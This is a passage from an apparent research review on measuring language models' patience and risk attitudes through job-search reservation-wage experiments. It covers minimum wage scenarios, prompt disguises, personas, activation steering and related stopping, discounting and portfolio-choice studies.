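Suppose the minimum wage is 140 and the worker's threshold is 173. If an employer raises an offer from 110 to 140, the worker still refuses it. If the offer disappears, the worker loses nothing, since a day without an offer is the same as a day with one the worker would refuse. In both cases the chance of getting an offer above 173 doesn't change, so G and the threshold stay the same. This holds for any degree of patience or risk aversion, as long as the minimum is below the worker's threshold.

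In the third case, a fresh draw from the legal offers replaces each forbidden one, so good offers arrive more often. About 37% of offers in the baseline example are below 140, so the chance of any given good offer rises by a factor of 1/0.63, or 1.59. Multiplying G by 1.59 raises the threshold to 179.

A minimum above the old threshold affects the worker in all three cases.

| What happens to offers below the minimum | Threshold with a minimum of 140 | Threshold with a minimum of 190 |
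|---|---|---|
| Employers raise them to the minimum | 173 | 187 |
| They disappear, and no offer comes that day | 173 | 166 |
| A legal offer replaces them | 179 | 202 |

If the minimum wage is 190 and employers raise their offers to meet it, the worker knows that tomorrow's wage will be at least 190 and would refuse anything below 187. No offer is that low, so the worker takes the first job available. If the low offers disappear instead, the threshold falls to 166, because the worker can no longer find the jobs paying between 173 and 190 that used to be worth taking. Only about 9% of days bring an offer. In the third case, the worker becomes choosier still and refuses legal offers below 202.

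If a researcher tests only legal wages, an optimal worker in the first two cases with a minimum of 190 accepts every wage on the list. The statistical test that Cook and colleagues used would then detect no switch from rejecting to accepting, and would classify the worker as having no reservation wage.

None of this allows for other changes in employers' behaviour. Flinn showed in 2005 that when workers and employers bargain over wages, a minimum wage can change reservation wages by changing the value of both unemployment and employment.

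### What minimum wages did to people

People treat a minimum wage as more than a change in the offer distribution. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, ran a laboratory labour market with 240 students in Zurich. Each session had six firms and eighteen workers. In every period the computer randomly matched each firm with three workers, and the firm chose one wage to offer them. Before seeing the offer, each worker stated the lowest wage they would accept. A worker who refused earned nothing in that period.

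Workers in this market didn't search but were matched at random each period, whatever they had done before, so refusing an offer didn't bring a better one. An income-maximising worker should therefore have accepted any positive wage, with or without a minimum wage.

Each session had fifteen periods without a minimum wage and fifteen with a minimum of 220, and half of the sessions began with the minimum. In the sessions that began without it, the average reservation wage was 145, and only 9% of stated reservation wages were 220 or higher. After the minimum came in, the average rose to about 223, and 49% were above 220. Many workers now refused a wage that they would have accepted before. Falk and colleagues attribute this to fairness, because a firm that pays 220 looks generous when it could have paid much less, but mean when 220 is the legal minimum.

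Removing the minimum wage didn't fully undo its effect. The median reservation wage was 200 after the minimum ended, compared with 150 in sessions that never had one. The averages differ much less (157 against 145) because the share of workers with very low reservation wages also rose, and that difference could be due to chance.

Even a non-binding wage figure can have some of this effect. In two further sessions, Falk and colleagues announced 220 as a guideline that firms were free to ignore. The average reservation wage rose from 115 to 154, about half as much as under the binding minimum, and almost nobody asked for more than 220. Two sessions isn't many, but the result suggests that part of the minimum wage's effect comes from simply announcing a figure. Real job seekers also respond to such figures, at least slightly. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomised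 experiment, found that a motivational recommendation combined with information about comparable people's reservation wages raised low reservation wages by 2.4%.

Either influence could affect a language model. Cook and colleagues found that most of their models divide money almost evenly when asked to share it, so a model might also treat a wage at the legal minimum as unfair. It might also copy a prominent number from the prompt, much as the Phi 4 family seems to do with the average offer.

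### Models as employers

The one experiment that has imposed a minimum wage on many language models made them employers rather than job seekers. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) required 43 models to hire one of two applicants as a dishwasher. One had a year of experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour. The other had no experience and asked for $13. In half of the scenarios, a minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to $15.

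The minimum wage raised the hired worker's average wage by $1.31 an hour, or by $1.98 when the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage request for the job. The hired worker's average experience rose by about one month without this reference wage and about three months with it. Horton and colleagues compare these results with Horton's field experiment in an online labour market, where employers who faced a randomly assigned minimum wage hired almost as often as before but chose more productive workers.

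Much of the wage increase is arithmetic. Horton and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that an increase is expected because the employer must hire someone. An employer that always picks the experienced applicant would pay an average of $14.50 without the minimum and $15.50 with it, an increase of $1.00. For an employer that always picks the cheaper applicant, the average would rise from $12.83 to $15.00, an increase of $2.17. Both results from the 43 models lie between these two increases, so they can be explained without any change in the models' preferences.

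The experience result is more informative. With the minimum in place, both applicants cost $15 whenever the experienced one asks for that much or less, so hiring the novice no longer saves money. The models responded to this, and they responded more when the reference wage had first made them more sensitive to price. The effect of the reference wage is the most relevant to job search, because the $12 figure changed whom the models hired without changing either applicant's request or experience. A minimum wage in a job-search prompt could have a similar effect, even where it doesn't change the best policy.

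### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary a minimum wage or an explicit search cost for a job-seeking language model and then measure its reservation wage. Some simulations use language models as job seekers but don't measure this. In *EconAgent* (2023), an early simulation of a whole economy, unemployed agents receive a random job offer and decide whether to work. The labour market in *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) assigns each job seeker a reservation wage in advance. *HouseholdBench* (2026) asks models to predict whether real survey respondents accepted a job offer, and includes each respondent's reservation wage in the information it provides.

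A researcher could keep the baseline example and use a fixed list of wages from 90 to 210 in steps of 2, since some of the predicted changes are only 4. The prompt would describe the original offer distribution and specify what happens to offers below any minimum wage. With ten repetitions of each question, the scenarios below would take fewer than 5,000 short replies per model, so the experiment would be cheap to run.

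| Scenario | β = 1 | β = 0.79 | Accept anything above 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 173 | 145 | 150 |
| Benefit of 100, and each refusal costs 20 | 169 | 138 | 150 |
| Benefit of 80, no cost | 169 | 138 | 150 |
| Minimum of 140, employers raise lower offers to it | 173 | 145 | 150 |
| Minimum of 140, lower offers disappear | 173 | 145 | 150 |
| Minimum of 140, legal offers replace lower ones | 179 | 153 | 150 |
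| Voluntary guideline of 190 | 173 | 145 | 150 |
| Minimum of 190 that the government has repealed | 173 | 145 | 150 |

The second and third scenarios are the most useful pair to compare. They leave the worker with the same income in every case, so the two thresholds should match whatever the model's patience or attitude to risk. If a model stops sooner when the prompt mentions a cost, it is reacting to the word, which would be evidence of an aversion to costs as such. The researcher wouldn't need to estimate β to detect this.

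The scenarios with a minimum of 140 work only for a model whose baseline threshold is above 140. Most of the models Cook and colleagues tested would have a lower threshold in this example, so the researcher should measure the baseline first and then set the minimum 10 or 20 below it. The wages offered should not fall below the minimum, because a model might reject them as illegal.

The guideline and the repealed minimum test for the pattern that Falk and colleagues found in people. Neither changes any future offer, so a threshold that rises from 173 towards 190 would have to come from fairness, imitation of people or anchoring on the number. A researcher could test for anchoring by putting an irrelevant 190 in the prompt, such as a bus number. A frontier model might ignore the guideline when the prompt tells it to maximise lifetime income but follow it when the prompt leaves the goal open,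 so it would be worth running every scenario with both prompts.

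## What happens when the wording, persona or internal state is changed

If β measured a fixed trait, a new story with the same numbers should leave it unchanged, and directly altering the model's patience should change it. Cook and colleagues rewrote the prompt's story, gave the models characters to play, and altered their internal activations. The new stories changed β a great deal, but the characters hardly changed it. Altering the activations had the intended effect on β in some models but not in others.

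### The job search in disguise

A model that recognises McCall's problem, as many did in early tests, may just recall the solution. Its choices then reveal little about how it would act in an unfamiliar setting. To prevent this, Cook and colleagues wrote two prompt masks, versions of the problem that keep the mathematics but change the story, in this case to one about a sale.

In the market game, the model is a seller with one unit of a good. The unemployment benefit becomes a "reserve price", which the seller scores in every period without a trade. After accepting an offer, the seller scores the amount offered each period until the game ends. In the asset game, the model owns a financial instrument that pays a fixed dividend, and other traders offer to buy it for a fixed payment per period. The risk of death becomes a risk that the market collapses and all payments stop.

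The table shows each model's typical β in the asset game and how it changes under the other two wordings. The scenario is the same kind as in the earlier job-search estimates.

| Model | β in the asset game | Change in the market game | Change in the job search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | +0.05 | +0.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
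| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | – | −0.52 |

With the baseline example's numbers, Mistral Small 3.1 would accept no offer below about 134 as a job seeker, but its minimum would fall to 109 as the owner of an asset. OLMo 2's minimum would instead rise from 122 as a job seeker to 164 as an owner.

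Mistral Small 3.2's results are a reason not to read the table too literally. Its thresholds are about 11 higher in the market game than in the asset game, but its β is lower, probably because the β estimates leave out thresholds below the benefit. If the asset game produced more of those thresholds, they would lower its average threshold without affecting its average β.

### Does the gap measure textbook knowledge?

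Cook and colleagues suggest that the last column might show the effect of knowing McCall's model. If so, this knowledge raises β for most models, so they look more patient in the job search than they are, but lowers it for OLMo 2 and Phi 4, which look less patient than they are. The team adds that other interpretations are possible and that the question needs further analysis.

The two exceptions are a serious problem for this reading. A model that recalled the textbook solution and applied it to lifetime income would have a β of 1, and one that used a typical textbook value would have a β of about 0.95. Knowledge should therefore move every model's β closer to 1, but OLMo 2's falls from 0.96 to 0.44. No result could contradict the theory if a gap in either direction counted as evidence of knowledge.

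The market game provides another test. If the asset and market games both hide the textbook problem, a model should show the same underlying patience in each. Gemma 3 does and Mistral Small 3.1 nearly does, so this explanation remains plausible for those two. Phi 4, however, has a β of 0.58 in the asset game, 0.24 in the market game and 0.20 in the undisguised version. Knowledge of job-search theory can't explain the difference between the two games, because both are about trading.

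Cook and colleagues also don't report how often each model recognised the problem under each wording. Asking the models wouldn't settle this, because language models' explanations of their own reasoning are fragile evidence, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns. The same paper notes that researchers who simulate people with language models rarely check whether their prompts overlap with the models' training data.

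### Are the three stories the same problem?

The prompts share an equation, but a careful reader could still solve them differently. The market game has the most obvious flaw. In ordinary trading language, a reserve price is the lowest price a seller will accept. A model that reads the phrase this way will accept anything above that price, which in the baseline example means a threshold just over 100 and a β close to zero. The prompt later calls the same number the seller's "private reservation price", which is almost the term economists use for the answer. Five of the six models with a market-game estimate have a β between 0.14 and 0.29, about what this misreading would produce.

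The market game also gives less information about the offers. It provides the mean and spread of prices "in previous rounds", without specifying that future offers will be similar or normally distributed. A seller who expects prices to fall should accept a lower offer.

In the asset game's wording, other traders "can" make an offer, so one may not arrive every period. This matters little. If offers came only half the time, a fully patient worker's threshold in the baseline example would fall from 173 to 163, and the usual formula would still give a β of 0.95.

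The job search runs in days, while the other two stories run in unspecified periods. Companies often pay dividends quarterly, so a model might treat each period as a quarter. Anyone who discounts the future discounts a quarter more than a day, so β should be somewhat lower in the asset game even for a model with no training on McCall's work, but ordinary impatience is far too weak to produce a β of 0.18. Most people also want to leave unemployment, while the owner of a dividend-paying asset is comfortable, so text about unemployment might well push a model towards taking a job.

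These differences are easy to remove. The asset game could keep its story but use days, and the market game could call the benefit "income while you wait". If β still moved by 0.3 or 0.4, the story itself would be the likely cause.

### Disguise the task or explain it?

The best argument for disguising an experiment is that naming it can produce the result by itself. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated classic psychology experiments on language models, separately varying whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. One was Asch's conformity test, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. When the prompt named the test, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, followed the group 83% of the time on the textbook material and 39% on the invented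 material. It never did so without the name. Two Llama models hardly conformed either way.

This design would suit the job search better than masks alone. A researcher could run the job story and the asset story with and without a sentence that identifies McCall's problem. The change in β within each story would estimate the effect of naming the problem, and any gap between the stories when both name McCall would have to come from something else. Bose cautions that a name may work as an instruction. The name "Asch conformity" is more or less an instruction to conform. McCall's name is a weaker hint, but a model may also recognise the problem without being told, and comparing prompts with and without the name can't measure that.

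*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) argues for the opposite approach. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. About 1,000 people answered the same kind of question and bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

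The model didn't hold everything else constant. When Gui and Toubia raised the price and asked it to fill in missing details, it gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, higher prices for rival products and a later expiry date. These things do go together in real shops. The prompt could therefore be read as two questions, which no model can answer correctly with one reply: what a shopper does when a price happens to be high, and what the same shopper would do if an experimenter set it high.

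Adding details to the prompt helped only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival product, the simulated shoppers decided on that comparison alone, buying Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise refusing. They got better results by telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. Across several generations of GPT models, this reduced the error in predicting people's purchases by 1% to over 60%.

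Disclosure may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Gui and Toubia judged prompts by how well they predicted human purchases. A preference audit has no such target because it is meant to find out how the model itself chooses, and asking for an expert prediction would produce a forecast of what a worker would do.

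Still, their objection applies to the job search, because each wage appears in a separate prompt. A model that sees an offer of 110 might conclude that this worker has few skills and will keep getting poor offers, despite the average given in the prompt. The researcher can prevent this by saying that today's wage is a random draw and that tomorrow's doesn't depend on it. This discloses enough of the design to remove the ambiguity without naming McCall or describing the solution, so the researcher can follow both pieces of advice.

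### Personas

Cook and colleagues took 60 characters from Nemotron-Personas, a set of fictional Americans that NVIDIA generated to match US population statistics. Each had an age, an occupation, a home town and a short description. One was a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia with "Southern charm" and an occasional competitive streak. The researchers prompted the model to think or respond like each character.

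The personas were first tested in the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say, so a selfish player offers nothing. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for every other model listed.

In the job search, personas explained between 0.6% and 6.2% of the variation, and only 1.3% for Gemma 3. Even these figures are too high, because dozens of persona variables will always fit some noise. After the standard adjustment, the share is 5.6% for Mistral Small 3.1, about 1% for Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.2, and practically zero for the rest. If individual estimates of β have a standard deviation of 0.25, a share of 1% means that personas typically differ by about 0.025. Changing the asset to a job moved Gemma 3's β by almost ten times as much.

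Cook and colleagues found this curious because they had expected the characters to convey different levels of patience and risk tolerance. The goal in the prompt may explain the result. The first-person dictator prompt only asks what share the model would offer, so a generous secretary and a ruthless trader can differ. The job-search prompt tells the worker to maximise lifetime income, and a secretary and a trader who follow that instruction should have the same threshold. The weak effect of personas may therefore show only that the models put the stated goal ahead of the biography, so it isn't evidence that their patience is a fixed trait.

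Personas can have large effects when their text bears on the choice. In Bose's conformity test, one sentence describing the model as someone who values group harmony raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46% when the prompt also named the experiment. Bose sees this more as obedience to an instruction than as a change of personality, because the sentence nearly describes the behaviour under test. A job-search persona who "has rent due on Friday" would have the same drawback, but a null result with it would be much more informative than one with a competitive secretary.

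### Pushing on the model from inside

A control vector changes a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a prompt. To build one, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in only a few words and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The average difference over many pairs should point in the direction of the concept that separates the prompts. The researcher then adds a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers a new question, using a positive multiple to push the model towards the concept or a negative one to push it away.

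For the dictator game, one prompt in each pair described a "rationally optimizing" agent and the other a "fair and equitable" one. Cook and colleagues built two vectors for the job search, one from pairs about patience and one from pairs about risk tolerance.

The risk vector moved Phi 4's β over a wide range, up to about 0.85. Gemma 3's β did not change at any plotted strength, and several other models were also hard to shift. The patience vector had much the same effects.

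Phi 4's response shows that the added vector affects its choices, but not that it affects patience. A vector that made the model more likely to answer "no" would also raise its threshold and therefore its β. A researcher could check for this by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions under the same vector. The upper limit, 0.85, is also the β that the above-average rule gives in the baseline example. Given this match and Phi 4's existing heavy reliance on the average, steering may move the model from one rule of thumb to another instead of along a scale of patience.

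The two vectors may also point in nearly the same direction, in which case similar effects would be expected. Measuring the angle between them would take a few lines of code.

More recent work on simpler choices has had clearer results. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) built a direction in the model's activations from short-term and long-term answers to 400 planning questions, then tested it on offers of money now or later. Without steering, the later offer had to be on average 2.7 times the immediate one for Qwen3-32B to choose it. At the strongest setting, this ratio rose to 8.3 with steering towards the short term and fell to 1.1 with steering towards the long term. A random vector of the same size had smaller and inconsistent effects, a control that Cook and colleagues don't report for the job search. Mráz and Shenk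 warn that their direction may also encode urgency or abstraction, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract.

Gemma 3's lack of response could therefore mean that it has a firm disposition, or that the vector was poorly constructed or applied at the wrong layer. Two other studies make the second explanation quite plausible. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to change how the older Gemma 2 9B chose between gambles and sure sums. A vector built from contrasting words about risk and safety had little effect, but vectors fitted to the model's own earlier judgements of gambles could make it take more or less risk. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the researchers could best read a small Qwen model's time preference several layers above those where steering worked best.

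Steering can affect Gemma 3, since the fairness vector raised its dictator-game offers at extreme strengths. Patience in a search may be harder to isolate. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering often has the opposite effect on individual prompts even when it works on average, and that it is unreliable when a model doesn't represent the behaviour as one coherent direction. They could partly predict success from how similar the differences between the paired prompts were. Running that check on the patience pairs would help to explain Gemma 3's result.

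### What the instability means

Changing the mask from asset to job raises Mistral Small 3.1's β by 0.46 and lowers OLMo 2's by 0.52. The story therefore matters, but if it alone determined the answer, β would move in the same direction in both models. This counts against a commentary on the experiment in the newsletter The One Percent Rule, which argues that a model has no preference to measure, only a reflection of the story it receives, so a preference audit may be impossible.

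A more moderate view is that models have preferences that depend on the context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked the same questions plainly and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On Llama 3.3 70B, a new context significantly changed the ranking of countries in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for a paraphrase and 5% for a change in sampling randomness. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as money for lives saved, differed between contexts by a factor of about 2.5 for a typical pair, but the broad order of outcomes hardly changed.

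Trhlik and colleagues also found that the plain question was itself an unusual context, not a neutral average of the others. By that reasoning, the job search is one context among several, and the masks are not distortions of a true measurement. A bank that wants to know how a model will sell assets should test it on selling assets. But even a preference that depends on context must be stable within one. Within the job story, Gemma 3's β is roughly stable, while Phi 4's changes with the benefit.

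The remaining possibility is that each model has one preference and the experiment measures it badly. Random error can't fully explain the results, since the largest shifts between stories are about ten times their standard errors. Systematic error could, and the "reserve price" wording is a good candidate for its source.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested more directly whether inconsistent choices come from noise around a single ranking. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. If noise were the explanation, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as reliably. The models broke this rule more often than noise would explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several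 consistent rankings often predicted their choices better.

These rankings could be competing guesses or shortcuts rather than values. OLMo 3 appeared to use nearly five different rankings for which city has more people, and some of those probably were guesses or shortcuts, since the question has a correct answer. A model could also switch between thresholds in a job search. If it accepts offers above 125 in half of its replies and above 150 in the other half, the step-function test treats many of its answers between those wages as slips. Cook and colleagues could check for this by repeating each wage many times. The acceptance rate would jump to about half at 125, stay level, and jump again at 150, whereas noise around a single threshold would make it rise smoothly.

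## Other tests of stopping, patience and risk attitude in language models

The job-search prompt combines a stopping problem, a choice about delay and a gamble. Other experiments test these separately, so they can show whether models that accept a job early also stop early in other tasks or prefer to get money sooner. The results generally don't match those from the job-search prompt. In the stopping tests, some models search too long and others stop too soon. Recent models look patient when choosing between money now and money later. They do dislike risk, but probably too mildly to explain most of the thresholds that Cook and colleagues found.

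### Checking a box before guessing

Ding and colleagues used a box puzzle that closely resembles job search, because delay reduces the prize by a stated amount and a best policy exists. Each puzzle had three boxes and a prize initially worth 1, and each check multiplied the prize by a discount factor β. They gave Qwen3-8B 100 of these puzzles in each of four conditions.

| Prompt gives each box's probability | Thinking | Puzzles played by the best policy | Average prize |
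|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |

The best policy earns 0.649. The third row most closely matches the plain chat models in the job search, which knew the offer distribution and had to answer immediately.

In that condition, the model tended to check too much. In one puzzle, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and β was only 0.2. An impatient player would have guessed the second box immediately, which is worth 0.68. The model checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third, a plan worth about 0.05. The result also counts against a general habit of finishing quickly. Such a habit should have shown up here, because each check adds a turn to the conversation, whereas refusing a job offer in the Federal Reserve experiment adds none.

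(The rule that Ding and colleagues state, which is to check whenever no box's probability exceeds β, is exact for two boxes but checks slightly too often with three. Suppose three boxes are equally likely and β is 0.4. Guessing now is worth 0.333. Checking one box first is worth 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.267, because a check that finds nothing still leaves a coin toss. This probably affects only a few puzzles in a hundred, far too few to explain the gap between 20% and 94%.)

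Ding and colleagues then tried the same model on obscure factual questions, where it could look up a document before answering. A lookup multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Always looking things up raised accuracy from 23% to 58%, but earned slightly less than never doing so (0.213 against 0.226). With thinking off, the model looked things up 98% of the time, regardless of the factor. With thinking on, it did so 61% of the time, but the factor still had only a weak effect on its choice.

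The model responded better to cost when the prompt also gave it a calibrated estimate of its own chance of knowing the answer. It now made more lookups when the cost was low and fewer when it was high. The overall lookup rate rose slightly, to 65%, but that total alone would not have revealed the change.

In a third task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format, and could either test its guesses about the format or run its code without testing. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each step raised the model's reward, but the trained model always tested first, however small the penalty for running the code. It adapted to the relative penalties only when the prompt included estimated probabilities for each format.

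### Paying to see what is in a basket

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game in which people spend points on information before making a choice. A table shows the player the value of each prize but hides how many of each prize are in each basket. Revealing one of these numbers usually deducts 2 points. Picking a basket at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

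Some of the eight models searched far too little and others far too much. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always picked a basket without revealing anything and earned 147 points. The count of numbers GPT-4o mini revealed was often a multiple of five, apparently because it uncovered whole rows or columns, and it earned 143, which is worse than choosing blindly. These were the two weakest models, and their scores were so close that earnings alone would not show whether a model had stopped too early or too late. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both earned 163, slightly above the human average of 161.

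The researchers also offered a default basket that the player could accept or decline, which raised GPT-4o mini's average from 143 to 179.5 points. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had exactly the same average, most likely because all four models accepted the default every time. People earned 175 points. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so taking it without searching was close to the best policy, which shows that accepting the first offer is not in itself a mistake.

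*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports how 14 models responded to a suggestion of a random basket, using results from the later journal version of the study. When the suggestion came at the start of the game, people accepted it 35% of the time, and many models accepted it much more often. When it came after the player had already chosen a basket, people accepted it 25% of the time, but some models did so only 7% to 13% of the time. If these were the same models, the pattern would look like a habit of taking the first decent option, because plain obedience would have made them accept the late suggestion too.

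Unlike Qwen3-8B, which ignored the price of a lookup, the models in this game reacted to prices, but they followed a low price without weighing what they would learn. In some rounds, revealing the numbers for one randomly chosen prize cost 1 point instead of 3. This information was often of little use because the prize might be worth almost nothing. According to Dolan, people followed such a misleading discount 57% of the time, and most of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. A model with either weakness would respond poorly to a search cost in a job-search prompt.

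Cherep and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did little to correct the models' search habits. In the journal version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), they report that newer reasoning models sometimes came closer to human sensitivity, but the improvement took a great deal of computation. Dolan puts the extra cost of running such agents at 30 to 100 times that of standard models, which is a search cost for whoever pays for the agent.

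### When to stop improving and start collecting

Zhang and Zhao, in *The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (2024), gave language models a game that Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths had already tested on people. A player has ten steps and a supply of crystals. At each step, the player either collects a crystal's value in points or tries to fuse two crystals into a better one. A fusion earns no points immediately and may fail. The best plan is to fuse for a while and then collect until the end. Depending on the round, a player can stop fusing too early or too late.

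Let s be the chance that a fusion succeeds and g the factor by which it multiplies the crystal's value. One attempt then multiplies the value by 1 + s(g − 1) on average. With R steps left, collecting every time earns R times the current value. Fusing once and then collecting earns R − 1 times a value that has grown by this factor on average. Another fusion is therefore worthwhile if

R > 1 + 1/[s(g − 1)]

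With an 80% chance of tripling the value, the right side is 1.6, so the player should fuse nine times and collect once. With a 20% chance of a 50% gain, the right side is 11, so the player should never fuse.

The table shows the most common number of fusions before switching for each of the two stronger models. The percentages are the expected loss of points from switching after that many fusions instead of at the best step.

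| Chance of success | Value multiplied by | Best number of fusions | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 9 | 5 (89% loss) | 5 (89% loss) |
| 80% | 1.5 | 7 | 5 (15% loss) | 6 (5% loss) |
| 20% | 3 | 7 | 6 (5% loss) | 2 (50% loss) |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0 | 5 (19% loss) | 3 (7% loss) |

Impatience can't explain this pattern. A model that cared mainly about early points would switch too soon in the first three rows, as both models did, but it would start collecting at once in the last row. Both models kept fusing there when they should have stopped. GPT-4 switched to collecting after five or six fusions in every row, although the best number ranged from nine to zero. It seems to have spent roughly half the game building and half collecting, much like a job seeker who sets a reservation wage halfway between the benefit and the average offer. Llama reacted to the chance of success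 but hardly to the size of the gain.

The samples are small and the models are old. Zhang and Zhao report that GPT-3.5, which often switched back and forth, followed a single-switch plan in 71.4%, 14.3%, 57.1% and 28.6% of rounds across the four conditions. These percentages equal 5/7, 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, so each condition probably had only one session of seven rounds. GPT-4's tendency to switch in the middle could look much less regular with more data.

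Zhang and Zhao also put the formula in the prompt, along with an example of perfect play. This helped less than they had hoped until they asked the models to explain why the example was right. The best-performing model in each condition then most often kept fusing up to the correct step. Some of this may be copying, since the example already contained the answer. The models also tended to start close to the best policy and drift away from it in later rounds, while people moved towards it. The Federal Reserve experiment could not detect this kind of drift because its questions were separate.

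### Money now or later

Patience can be tested directly, without a search. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and were released between May 2024 and November 2025. Fish and colleagues raised the later sum in small steps, repeated each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions.

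Fish and colleagues then looked for the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices. A perfectly consistent chooser with a rate of 6% would refuse every later sum worth less than $100 at that rate and accept every sum worth more, so its choices would form a single step from refusal to acceptance. For each rate from 0% to 20%, they measured the distance between the step for that rate and the model's choices. They took the rate with the smallest distance as the estimate, and one minus that distance as a "reliability score". Cook and colleagues also fitted a step but either accepted or rejected it, whereas this score measures how well the step fits.

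The estimated rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most were between 4% and 8%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 11.3%, compared with 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models were not always more patient, but newer models were generally more consistent. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability score of at least 0.80, and GPT-5 reached 0.98.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether models could discount correctly. They told the model which interest rate the user wanted it to apply and offered sums just above and just below the break-even point. All 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so an inability to discount can't explain a high estimated rate. The job-search experiment has no equivalent check, but researchers could easily add one by stating a value for β in the prompt and seeing whether the model's threshold moves to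 the right place.

Fish and colleagues also tested six models while giving the user one of 36 different names. The name had no significant effect on the estimated rate, and the choice of model explained 98% of the variation. But changing a name is a far smaller change than turning a job into a financial asset, so this doesn't show that the rates would stay the same in a different scenario.

The low rates may reflect financial knowledge more than patience. An adviser choosing between $100 today and $105 in a year will ask what $100 could earn in the meantime, however much the adviser dislikes waiting. Rates of 4% to 8% are similar to returns on savings and investments, and the prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of a patient character. They are better evidence against a strong preference for early money, because a model that acted on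 that preference would have turned down most of the later sums. Fish and colleagues use the scores mainly to rank models, and leave open whether the estimated rates apply in other settings.

The older evidence on patience is mixed. Chen and co-authors found in 2023 that GPT was more patient than people, while Ross, Kim and Lo found in 2024 that every model they tested was less patient. We can infer little about current models from either result.

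### Choosing between portfolios

If models look patient about money, risk aversion is the next possible explanation for early stopping. Buchanan and Foster measured it, without using thinking modes, in seven open-weight models and five closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described only by expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

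They assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, is

V = μ − a(σ² + μ²)

where a larger a means more risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive a, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. To see what this means, take a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen3-8B would give it up for one with a standard deviation of 10% only if the safer portfolio returned at least 7.4%. Ministral 3 would accept a return of just 2%.

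If the portfolio is the chooser's entire wealth, Ministral 3's value of a corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 2 to 3. In the baseline job-search example, a fully patient worker with that much risk aversion would set a threshold of roughly 160, compared with 173 for a risk-neutral worker. The typical job-search estimates convert to thresholds between 110 and 147. So even Ministral 3, the most risk-averse of these twelve models, would set a threshold above that range if its attitude to portfolio risk carried over to wages.

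The portfolio result might not carry over to job search. The word "portfolio" encourages caution, and a model that reasons before answering may behave differently. Tak and colleagues' small Qwen3 model, which reasoned first, showed almost no risk aversion. The concern about reasoning applies less to the plain chat models in the job search, which also answered without reasoning first.

All the models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and they seldom made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But they were much less consistent when something irrelevant changed. When both options were the same portfolio, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and most of the others put nearly all the probability on one label. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.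 The average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

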